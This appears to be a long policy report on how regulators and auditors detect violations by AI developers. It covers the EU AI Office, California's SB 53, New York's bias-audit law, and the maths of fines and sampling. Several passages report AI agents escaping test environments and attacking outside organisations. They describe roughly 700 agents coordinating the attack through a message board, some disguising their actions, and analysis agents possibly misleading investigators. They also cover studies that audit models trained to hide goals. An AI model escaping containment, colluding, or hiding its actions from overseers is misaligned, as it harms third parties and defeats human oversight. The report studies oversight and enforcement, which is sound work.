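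To check an answer, the AI Office has to examine the model. Before its powers began, it could do this only if the developer agreed. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it, according to The Next Web. A developer can now be fined just for blocking an evaluation. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building its own secure test environments. These should help it find dangerous abilities in a model, but evaluating a model would not have revealed the broken isolation in OpenAI's own test environment.

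### The record in the United States

The Midas Project made the first public allegation under SB 53, using documents that OpenAI had published. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and it bans misleading statements about compliance. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving their developers or sabotaging safety research. According to Fortune (2026), the group alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which had reached the high-risk level, without those safeguards.

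OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. In its view, the safeguards are needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" the ability to act independently over long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the model's safety report.

The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI violated SB 53, and OpenAI disputes this. If the allegation is right, an outsider with no power to inspect the company detected a violation because the law requires companies to publish their frameworks. The outcome depends on how one reads a framework that OpenAI wrote and can revise. Under a law of this kind, a developer can lower its violation rate by promising less, so an evaluator should compare the frameworks from year to year before drawing conclusions from the number of breaches.

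California's attorney general relied on broader law when he sued OpenAI in November. According to the Los Angeles Times, he alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by disregarding safety and broke a state law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. His office says OpenAI misled the public and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and says it is strengthening its controls and isolating its tests better.

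These claims don't depend on whether SB 53 required a report, and SB 53's $1 million penalty limit doesn't apply to them. A broad law can therefore fill a gap in a specific one, though with less certainty and more delay. The state has to prove that the conduct was unfair, fraudulent or a nuisance, whereas proving a missed reporting deadline requires little more than checking dates. The suit also followed a public disclosure, so it is evidence that California is willing to act on a known incident, but not that it can find one.

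### Insiders as a source of detection

Employees can reveal some of what documents leave out, as they often did in the corporate frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied. A few dozen people at an AI developer may know that a test went wrong, while outsiders may have no way to find out.

The AI Office launched three reporting channels when its powers began. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* explains the differences:

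- **Whistleblower tool.** Engineers, contractors and others who work with a model provider can report anonymously in any official EU language. They can also answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without revealing who they are.
- **Complaints tool.** Anyone can report a suspected violation involving an AI system, but must give a name. This channel does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers.
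- **Downstream channel.** Companies that build products on somebody else's model can report that model's provider. They too have to identify themselves.

Only the first is likely to give early warning of a lapse inside a laboratory. A company that relies on a supplier's model may hesitate to accuse the supplier by name, and it rarely sees how the supplier runs its tests.

SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against "covered employees" who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law. These employees can sue and ask a court for an urgent order while the case continues. Developers must also set up an internal reporting channel and tell these employees about their rights. But the term covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a software engineer elsewhere in the company who notices strange network traffic may not qualify.

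SB 53 protects employees who report to the attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. It does not list private evaluators such as METR, although they are often better able than a state office to understand a technical warning.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how uncertain this position can be. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, as the Associated Press reported that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. OpenAI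 says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. Either way, the dismissals can affect detection, because other employees will decide whether to speak up based on what they believe happened. The three wrote that they feared a chilling effect on open disagreement about safety. A regulator could look for this effect by tracking the number of reports from each company over time, though a fall could also mean that there was less to report.

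### Whether the fines can deter a developer

In the simplest model, a developer complies when p × F exceeds g, its gain from the violation. Suppose it would gain 20 million dollars or euros by skipping safety tests and releasing a model a few weeks early. The table shows the detection rate at which the maximum fine would cancel that gain.

| Law and developer | Maximum fine | Detection rate needed |
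|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | None is high enough |
| New York, one later violation | $3 million | None is high enough |
| EU, yearly turnover of €400 million | €15 million | None is high enough |
| EU, yearly turnover of €1 billion | €30 million | 67% |
| EU, yearly turnover of €20 billion | €600 million | 3.3% |

A $1 million fine can't deter this developer, even if detection is certain, because the developer would still keep $19 million. California could fine it for several violations, but even if the state caught every one, it would have to prove more than 20 for the fines to exceed the gain.

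The EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, is a serious threat to a large company. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, so a detection rate above 3.3% would make the expected fine larger than a €20 million gain from breaking the law. But regulators seldom impose the maximum. If the typical fine were a tenth of it, or €60 million, the detection rate would have to exceed 33%. If an early release were worth €1 billion, a €600 million fine would be too small even if detection were certain.

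Fines are only part of what a violator stands to lose. With C for all the other costs of getting caught, the condition becomes

p × (F + C) > g.

Suppose the large developer's model earns €50 million a month in Europe, and the Commission fines the developer €60 million and keeps the model off the European market for four months. F + C is then €260 million, so a detection rate of 7.7% is enough to deter a gain of €20 million. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine. An order can also be easy to get around. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the model in question and is now using another.

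In California, deterrence depends almost entirely on costs other than the fine. If the chance of being caught (p) is 20%, those other costs (C) have to exceed $99 million to deter a violation that gains a developer $20 million. Lost customers, lawsuits and a damaged reputation could cost a large developer that much after a spectacular failure, but probably not after a missed deadline.

Low fines are a particular problem for reporting duties, because a developer that reports an incident suffers some of these costs at once. Suppose reporting would cost it $10 million in lost business. If it stays silent, there is a 30% chance that the incident comes out anyway, which would cost $15 million plus a $1 million fine. The expected cost of silence is 0.3 × $16 million, or $4.8 million, so silence is cheaper. A $20 million fine would raise this to $10.5 million, making reporting slightly cheaper.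 The regulator could also make reporting cheaper while keeping the fine at $1 million, by raising the chance of exposure to 63%, for example through better protection for whistleblowers.

### How much so short a record can show

By early December 2026, the AI Office had held its powers for four months and SB 53 had been in force for eleven. Escaped agents had caused incidents at several companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations, although Hugging Face noticed the attack on it first. Outside researchers revealed the German wiki and RubyGems incidents. No regulator was the first to find any of these five. KQED reports that OpenAI disclosed another case, in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, and The Brussels Times mentions similar cases at Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot.

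The five cases are a poor test of the AI Office's power to demand documents or access to models, because at least four of them took place before that power took effect on 2 August. Evaluators need incidents that began after that date, and the ones that take longest to surface will still be missing from the record.

The AI Office could identify companies that had published no training summary, and it sent them formal requests within three weeks of gaining the power to do so. Under the EU's reporting duty, OpenAI filed at least two reports, on the Hugging Face and German wiki incidents. The duty produced no report on the RubyGems incident, and the Commission learned enough to ask about it only because outsiders had investigated. The evidence on SB 53 shows that outsiders can check published promises, and that the most serious known incident of the year fell outside the law's duty to report.

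The figure of more than 30 requests measures activity, like the EPA's inspection counts, and does not show whether developers now break the rules less often. It would begin to serve as evidence of compliance if the Commission published how many recipients were in breach, how many corrected the problem and how long that took.

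## Estimating missed violations under existing AI rules

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have certain hiring software audited for bias. It took effect in July 2023, well before the laws on frontier developers, and outsiders have since checked how employers follow it and how well the city enforces it. Their findings are probably the best evidence so far on how much an AI regulator misses.

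### Who decides whether the law applies

Each year, an employer that uses a covered tool to choose among applicants or candidates for promotion must hire an independent auditor to test the tool for bias by sex and race. It must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

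The auditor compares how often the tool favours each group. If 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 45% ÷ 60%, or 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a very low ratio can still comply.

The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. Two employers can therefore use identical software while only one needs an audit, because they make decisions differently. Applicants can't see how employers make these decisions, and in practice employers judge for themselves whether the law applies.

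### A second review of the same audits

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the department had checked the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

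If all 17 are valid and include the one the department found, the sensitivity of the department's review (q) was 1 ÷ 17, or about 6%. The department had already opened the documents containing these problems. Some of the 17 may turn out to be lawful, which would raise q, but only to 20% if five were valid and 50% if two were. The comptroller's staff may also have missed some problems, which would lower q. Capture–recapture can't show how many they missed, because it needs more than one finding from the first reviewer.

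Nobody has established how many of the 17 potential violations are actual violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that they concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Both write for DCI Consulting, which conducts such audits. They add that the department declined to investigate all 17, though it may look into some. The department also said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but a reviewer who finds 6% of problems will see little evidence of non-compliance however common it is.

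DLA Piper reports that the department did not use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office, which had the expertise it lacked. These omissions seem to explain the low sensitivity. The department has since agreed to consult the technology office and strengthen its reviews.

Better reviews of this kind would still miss every employer that used a covered tool but posted no audit. The department took its 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, which researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled.

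### Complaints that never arrived

The department relied mainly on complaints to find such employers. The comptroller's staff tested this system by calling the city's 311 helpline with planted complaints. Operators misrouted 75% of the calls, so those calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation.

A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports 12 test calls and two real complaints in two years. Only three of the 12 calls got through, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. If it was 25% and all real complainants telephoned, the two complaints represent about eight attempts, and perfect routing would have brought the department only about six more complaints.

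The larger obstacle is probably that applicants don't know they have anything to complain about. In Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), the journalist Hilke Schellmann says that people are turned down or hear nothing, and never learn why. The department rejected the comptroller's recommendation to study why complaints are so rare.

### Employers that posted no audit

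*Null Compliance* (2024), an early study by Wright and colleagues, looked for posted audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, as a job applicant might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

Nobody knows how many of the 267 employers use a covered tool, so the violation rate can't be calculated from these numbers alone. They look like mass disobedience, and Schellmann drew a similar conclusion when a public tracker listed only 25 companies the following year. The next table shows the violation rate for several possible numbers of covered employers, assuming that the law covered all 14 that posted an audit and that the students overlooked no posted audits.

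| Share of employers using a covered tool | Employers that needed an audit | Of these, posted none | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 16 | 2 | 13% |
| 10% | 27 | 13 | 48% |
| 25% | 67 | 53 | 79% |
| 50% | 134 | 120 | 90% |

The students' results are consistent with several explanations for a missing audit. The employer may not use the kind of software the law covers, may have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that its software falls outside the law, or may never have heard of the law. It may be waiting for an auditor or withholding a finished audit. It may also have posted the audit on a page that the students didn't find. Wright and colleagues therefore use the term "null compliance" for cases in which an investigator can't tell whether a missing audit breaks the law.

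The researchers then emailed the employers, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said the law did not apply to them, and two supplied audits that the search had missed. If the same share of all employers without a known audit had one, the students would have missed about 29 audits, more than they found. Because this estimate rests on only two cases, the figure could be as low as four or as high as 94, and employers that reply to such emails may not be typical. Another employer said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, so its lack of an audit resulted from the law and did not breach it.

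Auditors also told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad audit, because it could help someone sue them for discrimination. A fine of $1,500 a day for one violation comes to $547,500 a year, so if the chance of detection is 6%, the expected fine is about $33,000. In 2023, iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that screened out older applicants. An employer would expect to save money by withholding a bad audit if it thought posting it would raise the risk of a similar settlement by more than nine percentage points.

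How often this happens is unclear. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, although auditors said that many tools on the market fall below that level. But in *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined a larger collection and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. Many employers therefore do publish unfavourable results.

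### Problems in the audits that employers did post

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit posted between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, covering 116 audits of particular tools and jobs.

The law requires employers to disclose when they began using a tool, but the researchers could not find this date for 86% of the 116 audits, or about 100. A missing date is much easier to interpret than a missing audit, because an employer that posts an audit has usually accepted that the law applies. However, one employer in the earlier study posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not covered, and the date may also appear elsewhere on a website. Even so, the number of missing dates makes the comptroller's count of 17 potential problems at 32 companies look low. If the comptroller's staff did not count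 missing dates, the department's true sensitivity may have been well below 6%.

Annual renewal is harder to judge. Of 25 reports from 2023, 13 were followed by a 2024 report. Some of the other 12 employers may have broken the law, but others may have stopped using the tool, and an audit from December 2023 was not yet due for renewal when the search ended. Some employers also replaced the old report with the new one at the same address, so an evaluator who had not saved a copy could no longer check what the employer had published the year before.

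The researchers found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, while an industry report says that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. The gap of 96 percentage points is not a violation rate either, because much of that software may only store and sort applications, and some of the companies may not use it for jobs in New York.

An audit can also meet the law's requirements and reveal little about discrimination. Some audits used invented test data, including applicant scores from a random number generator, and 83% lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, so the women's rate is 0.9 times the men's. If another 50 applicants of unknown sex were all women, the true ratio would be 0.6 if none of them advanced and 1.27 if all did. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation wherever an audit gave the number of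 applicants with missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others. A regulator that counted posted audits would record all of these employers as compliant.

### Missing evidence in 480 AI incidents

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (May 2026), Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz tried to measure compliance across many kinds of AI. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and removed cases such as scams and copyright disputes, which left 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. They then used software to search the reports for keywords and other signs that the organisations responsible had done what various rules require.

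In 77.1% of the incidents, the reports contained no evidence of the monitoring that the EU's AI Act requires after a high-risk system goes on the market. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applied to 219 incidents, and there was too little evidence to classify 92.2% of them.

The reports gave no information in either case, but the study counts this as non-compliance under the AI Act and as "insufficient evidence" under the GDPR. Of the 219 GDPR cases, about nine were non-compliant, eight were compliant and 202 were unknown. If the study counted those 202 as violations, as it does under the AI Act, the GDPR's non-compliance rate would rise from 4% to 96%. A reader comparing the published figures might conclude that companies obey the GDPR far more often than the AI Act, when much of the difference comes from how the study codes missing information.

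The reports' silence is weak evidence because journalists have little reason to mention a company's monitoring. They write about the person whom a chatbot harmed or a camera misidentified. If m is the share of organisations that monitored their systems, and r is the chance that a report mentions monitoring where it exists, then the share of incidents with evidence of monitoring is

m × r.

The study's figures imply that about 45 of the 480 incidents (9.4%) showed full or partial compliance with the monitoring duty. That would be the result if 9.4% of organisations monitored their systems and every report on them mentioned it, but also if half of organisations did and 19% of the reports on them mentioned it.

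Breaches of the duty to report serious incidents are similarly hard to count. The study found no sign of a report in 82.9% of the cases to which it applied this duty, but companies send these reports to an authority, which may not publish them. The public learned that OpenAI had reported the German wiki incident only because a Commission spokesman said so.

Mumtaz and colleagues also found that 87.5% of the 24 incidents that organisations detected themselves complied at least partly with the monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the 456 that outsiders detected. They warn that the first group is small and probably better run than most. A more basic problem is that the software used the way an incident came to light as one sign of whether monitoring had taken place, so some of the difference is built into the method. Outsiders detected 95% of these incidents, but their share of all AI incidents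 may be lower, because a company that quietly finds and fixes a fault is unlikely to appear in a public database.

### When missing evidence counts as a violation

Failure to find information is good evidence of a violation if the rule is already in force, clearly covers the firm and requires the information to be public, and if the search was careful enough to have found it. The European Commission could treat a missing summary of training data as good evidence of a violation for any model past its deadline. Most of the information missing from the hiring and incident studies does not meet all these conditions.

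| What is missing | Whether this shows a violation | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias audit on an employer's website | Only if the employer uses a covered tool | Records of how the employer weighs the tool's output |
| Date of first use in a posted audit | Probably, if the law covers the tool | A search of the rest of the website |
| Mention of monitoring in a news report | No | The company's monitoring plan and logs |
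| Public sign of an incident report | No | The authority's own files |

A regulator can often get information that outsiders lack by demanding documents. Wright and colleagues wrote that Local Law 144 gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the comptroller concluded that the law allows such investigations and that the department rarely conducts them. Lawmakers could also make it easier to check whether a system is covered. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that reduces applicants to a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Coverage under Connecticut's law will still depend on the employer's practice. The law takes effect in October 2027 and applies when a tool's output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

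The 77.1% is a share of all 480 incidents since 2020, but the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and many of its duties start later still. A company whose system failed in 2021 could not have violated the Act. The 77.1% also includes systems that may not be high-risk or may never have been on sale in the EU. The GDPR figures do not have the timing problem, because that law has applied since 2018.

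Assessing whether past conduct would have met a later standard can show lawmakers how much would have to change and provide a baseline for measuring the law's effect. But the result should not be called a compliance rate, and its value as a baseline is doubtful here. Companies will document more once the law requires it, so evidence of monitoring could become more common even if they monitored no more than before.

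### The detection rate in New York

The 480 incidents can't be used to calculate a detection rate for any regulator, because the study doesn't establish which of them involved a violation. The New York data allow a rough calculation. If the comptroller's 17 problems are all valid and 10% of the 267 employers in the student survey used a covered tool, the 13 of those users that posted no audit bring the total to 30 violations. The department found one of them, so the detection rate (p) was about 3%. If 25% of the employers used a covered tool, there were 70 violations and p was just over 1%. If the two complaints had each led the department to a further violation, these rates would rise to about 9% and 4%. The calculation combines two samples and leaves out most of the city's employers, so p could be lower still.

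These figures describe one city department that had little technical expertise and did not follow its own procedures. They can't be applied to the EU's AI Office, which has specialist staff and can test models itself. Nobody has yet rechecked a sample of the AI Office's work, as the comptroller did for the New York department.

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the New York department has a new commissioner, plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450, and in September announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. If the department finds 20 violations of Local Law 144 next year, the most likely reason will be that it has started to search thoroughly. To tell whether employers' behaviour had also changed, an evaluator would need the new staff to reread the original 32 audits by the same standard.

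## Designing an AI audit regime whose detection rate can be measured

The New York comptroller could recheck the city's work because the 32 bias audits were still available. A regime for frontier developers can plan for such checks from the start by keeping complete lists, choosing some checks at random and planting faults for auditors to find.

Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a regulator learns little from a random sample of companies. Suppose there are eight and two break a rule. The violation rate is 25%, but one more violator would raise it to 37.5%. The rate also doesn't distinguish a company that skipped one safety test in 200 from one that skipped them all. A regulator can inspect all eight companies, but it can't examine everything each one does, so it has to sample from each company's activities.

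### Sampling events within a firm

An auditor can sample training runs, model releases, safety decisions and entries in incident logs. Each event needs a yes-or-no question, such as whether the developer finished the tests in its safety plan before a release, or whether staff escalated an alert within the time the plan allows. If the answer is no, the event counts as a failure.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes this kind of sampling for AI research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and staff may approve work they don't understand. Under the proposal, an auditor picks a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and questions the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. If nobody can explain an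 important part of the work, the developer has to pause every release that depends on it.

If a share f of events are failures, the chance that n random checks include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

When 25% of events fail, 17 checks have a less than 1% chance of finding no failures. The next table gives the number of checks needed for other failure rates. Its first three rows are from Bodkin and colleagues, and the last uses the same formula.

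| Share of events that fail | Checks for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

An auditor could hold 17 oral examinations in a quarter but not 459, although 459 quick checks of log entries might be possible.

These numbers are correct only if a check never misses a failure. If checks catch only 60% of failures (q = 0.6), the auditor needs 29 checks instead of 17 when 25% of events fail, and 766 instead of 459 when 1% do.

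They also assume that failures are independent, which is doubtful inside a company. Suppose a quarter of the teams do everything wrong and the rest do everything right. An auditor who samples 17 events from only four teams will miss all the bad teams 32% of the time, so the chance of finding a failure is 68% instead of 99%. Spreading the checks across many teams avoids this.

Finding one failure takes far fewer checks than measuring how common failures are. If four of 17 random checks find a failure, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 50%. If none do, the auditor can rule out only rates above about 16%. Short lists are easier to audit. If a developer made 20 releases in a year and five broke the rules, 11 random checks would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of the five, though checking all 20 would be simpler.

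When failures are rare, auditors will find more of them by following warning signs, such as a large change to the code that hardly anyone reviewed. Bodkin and colleagues would allow this but recommend choosing some of the audits at random, because only random audits can give a failure rate for the whole company. Auditors could cancel a targeted audit if the work looked harmless, but they would have to carry out every random one.

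The developer usually supplies the list of events and may leave some out. An auditor can check the list against records that the developer keeps for other reasons. For example, the auditor could draw 100 large computing jobs from a data centre's usage records and see whether each appears on the list of training runs. If five don't, the list is missing about 5% of such jobs, and the missing ones may be those that most need checking.

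### How long a fault lasts under yearly audits

Some safeguards are permanent controls rather than events, such as a limit on who can copy a model's weights. Suppose a developer has 20 of them and an auditor checks eight each year, chosen by lot. If one control stops working, there is a 40% chance that the auditor looks at it and an 80% chance that the auditor then notices the fault (q = 0.8). Each audit therefore finds the fault 32% of the time, and three audits find it 69% of the time. By the formula for regular inspections, the expected delay is

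12 × (1/0.32 − 1/2) = 31.5 months,

or about 2.6 years. Major AI models came out roughly every 110 days, according to a 2024 estimate that Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) cite in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. At that pace, nearly nine would appear before the auditor found the fault.

| Schedule | Chance that one audit finds a given fault | Expected delay | Chance of finding it within 110 days |
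|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly, 8 of 20 controls, q = 0.8 | 32% | 31.5 months | 10% |
| Yearly, all 20 controls, q = 0.8 | 80% | 9 months | 24% |
| Quarterly, 8 of 20 controls, q = 0.8 | 32% | 7.9 months | 36% |
| Monthly automatic test of all 20, q = 0.5 | 50% | 1.5 months | 91% |

The automatic test does best even though it is the least sensitive, provided that it can detect the fault at all and that its misses are independent of one another. For controls that software can't test, the auditor could check eight each year in rotation. That would cut the expected delay from 2.6 years to about 1.9, but staff would know that the auditor wouldn't return to a control for at least two years after checking it. Choosing controls at random, while checking each one at least once every three years, is a reasonable compromise.

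Different parts of a company also need to be audited on different schedules. Gomez and colleagues judge that findings about a model's behaviour go out of date quickly, because users discover new ways around its safeguards, while findings about who can stop a release stay valid much longer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends yearly or half-yearly audits of slow-moving matters such as governance, a review whenever the developer trains or releases a model, and continuous automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest. A certificate would name the model version and safety settings it covers and lapse when they change materially. A review before each release is also the most likely to meet a deadline, because the developer can still hold the model back.

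### What auditors need to see

The share of violations an auditor detects depends heavily on how much access the auditor has. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from a short test of one system to permanent oversight of a whole company. The costs below are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it is likely to miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
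| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the model through its interface and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in the documents | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of training logs, decision records and staff interviews | Negligence and selective reporting of good test results | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
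| AAL-3, high | Several years; every model's internals and any part of the company | Most concealment and large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Small hidden training runs and selective disclosure | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

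Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought that AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. Until then, auditors' q will be close to zero for faults that a company skilfully hides, even if it is high for other faults, so a regulator should report q separately for the two kinds. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 will be much more useful if auditors get AAL-2 access rather than AAL-1.

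METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how limited access affects an investigation. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their access was good in some respects. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of what agents had done and thought, which it said were unredacted, and they spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. However, most of the records lacked a small part of the agent's activity. The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had used a shared message board and about 700 of these had joined the attack.

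But OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It defined the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the team read dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about the agents' behaviour. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope. The investigators had to ask for data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't run the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except a description of the scope and terms.

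The investigators also had far too much to read in six days. Many records ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents. These agents made errors that the team took some time to notice, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The agents doing the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that some of their analysis was deliberately misleading. An automatic search found 96 records in which agents had disguised their actions, but it missed several cases the investigators knew about. Those known cases could have served as a rough planted test. If the team had prepared 50 altered records in advance and mixed them with the rest, it could have estimated the search's q.

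The investigators measured how complete their data was. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board and looked in their records for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. On their first visit they had received only about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Their comments on the gaps led OpenAI to provide a much broader set on the third visit. Any auditor who works from a company's files could use the same sampling method to check whether the files are complete.

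### Who chooses and pays the auditor

METR took no payment from OpenAI, although it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. Its staff write that they knew a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. An auditor that depends on the company for fees as well as access has a stronger reason to go easy on it.

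The best field evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Gujarat study by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Auditors chosen and paid by the plants had failed to report most violators. For about half the plants, selected at random, the researchers and the state regulator instead assigned auditors by lot and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams repeated a random share of the auditors' readings, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more.

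Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants responded by polluting less. Because the experiment changed several rules together, it can't show how much each one contributed. A government that copied only the central fund might get a much smaller effect. Repeating a reading at a chimney is also easier than repeating an assessment of a company's safety culture.

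Brundage and colleagues want AI auditing to move away from payment by the audited company, and would require this at AAL-3. They also suggest standard contracts, so that developers can't shop for a lenient auditor. In other fields, an auditor's independence is questioned when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its income. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay below 15%. There may not be that many, in which case the firm would have to take on other work or the rule would have to be looser.

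If auditors were paid for each violation they find, those who deter violations would earn no reward, a problem that Buechel and Muehlheusser described for public agencies. *Both eyes open* (Bova 2024) models it for AI. Suppose a thorough audit costs $1 million more than a superficial one that finds nothing. The government can't tell the two apart, but AI companies can, and they behave safely only if their auditor is thorough. The government offers $1.2 million for each unsafe company an auditor catches. A thorough auditor's clients all behave safely, so the auditor earns no reward and is $1 million worse off than a superficial one. A larger reward would not help, because there would still be no unsafe companies to catch. In the long run, auditors stop investing in better methods and companies go back to being unsafe.

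Bova's alternative, vigilant incentives, is to pay every auditor $1.2 million per client and take the money back if the auditor missed a violation. The thorough auditor keeps the payment and comes out $200,000 ahead, while the superficial auditor has to return it. If superficial auditors never find anything, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of thorough work.

This depends on the government learning about missed violations. If it learns of only a share m of them, a superficial auditor keeps the payment the rest of the time, and thorough work pays only if the payment is more than $1 million ÷ m, which is $10 million per client when m is 10%. Random repeat audits and planted faults can raise m, because the government can also reclaim the money when an auditor misses a planted fault. The basic model has 50 AI companies, and the incentives work less well with about ten, which is closer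 to the number at the frontier. The incentives can also slow companies down when the risk is low.

Regulators also have to decide how much to tell developers about the checks. In *Governing AI Forgetting*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) model a regulator that tests whether companies have removed people's personal data from trained models. They find that it is more cost-effective for the regulator to announce how intensively it will test than to keep this secret, because companies adjust to a commitment they can see. The model concerns data deletion, but a regulator of frontier developers could do something similar by publishing the number of random checks and keeping each target secret until the day of the check.

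### Planted tests of AI auditors

Researchers can train a model to have a hidden fault and then ask an auditor to find it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025) reports results for AI agents working as auditors. One agent had to find the secret goal of a model trained to hide it, a challenge Anthropic had earlier set for human teams, and succeeded in 42% of attempts. Another agent, which tested models through hundreds of conversations, found seven of ten planted behaviours.

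*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 56 models that were trained not to confess. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or a secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. With its best tool, which used another AI to generate many varied prompts, it succeeded 58% of the time. Tools that examine the model's internal workings helped less, and one lowered the success rate to 22.3%. More access therefore doesn't guarantee a higher q if the auditor can't interpret what it reveals.

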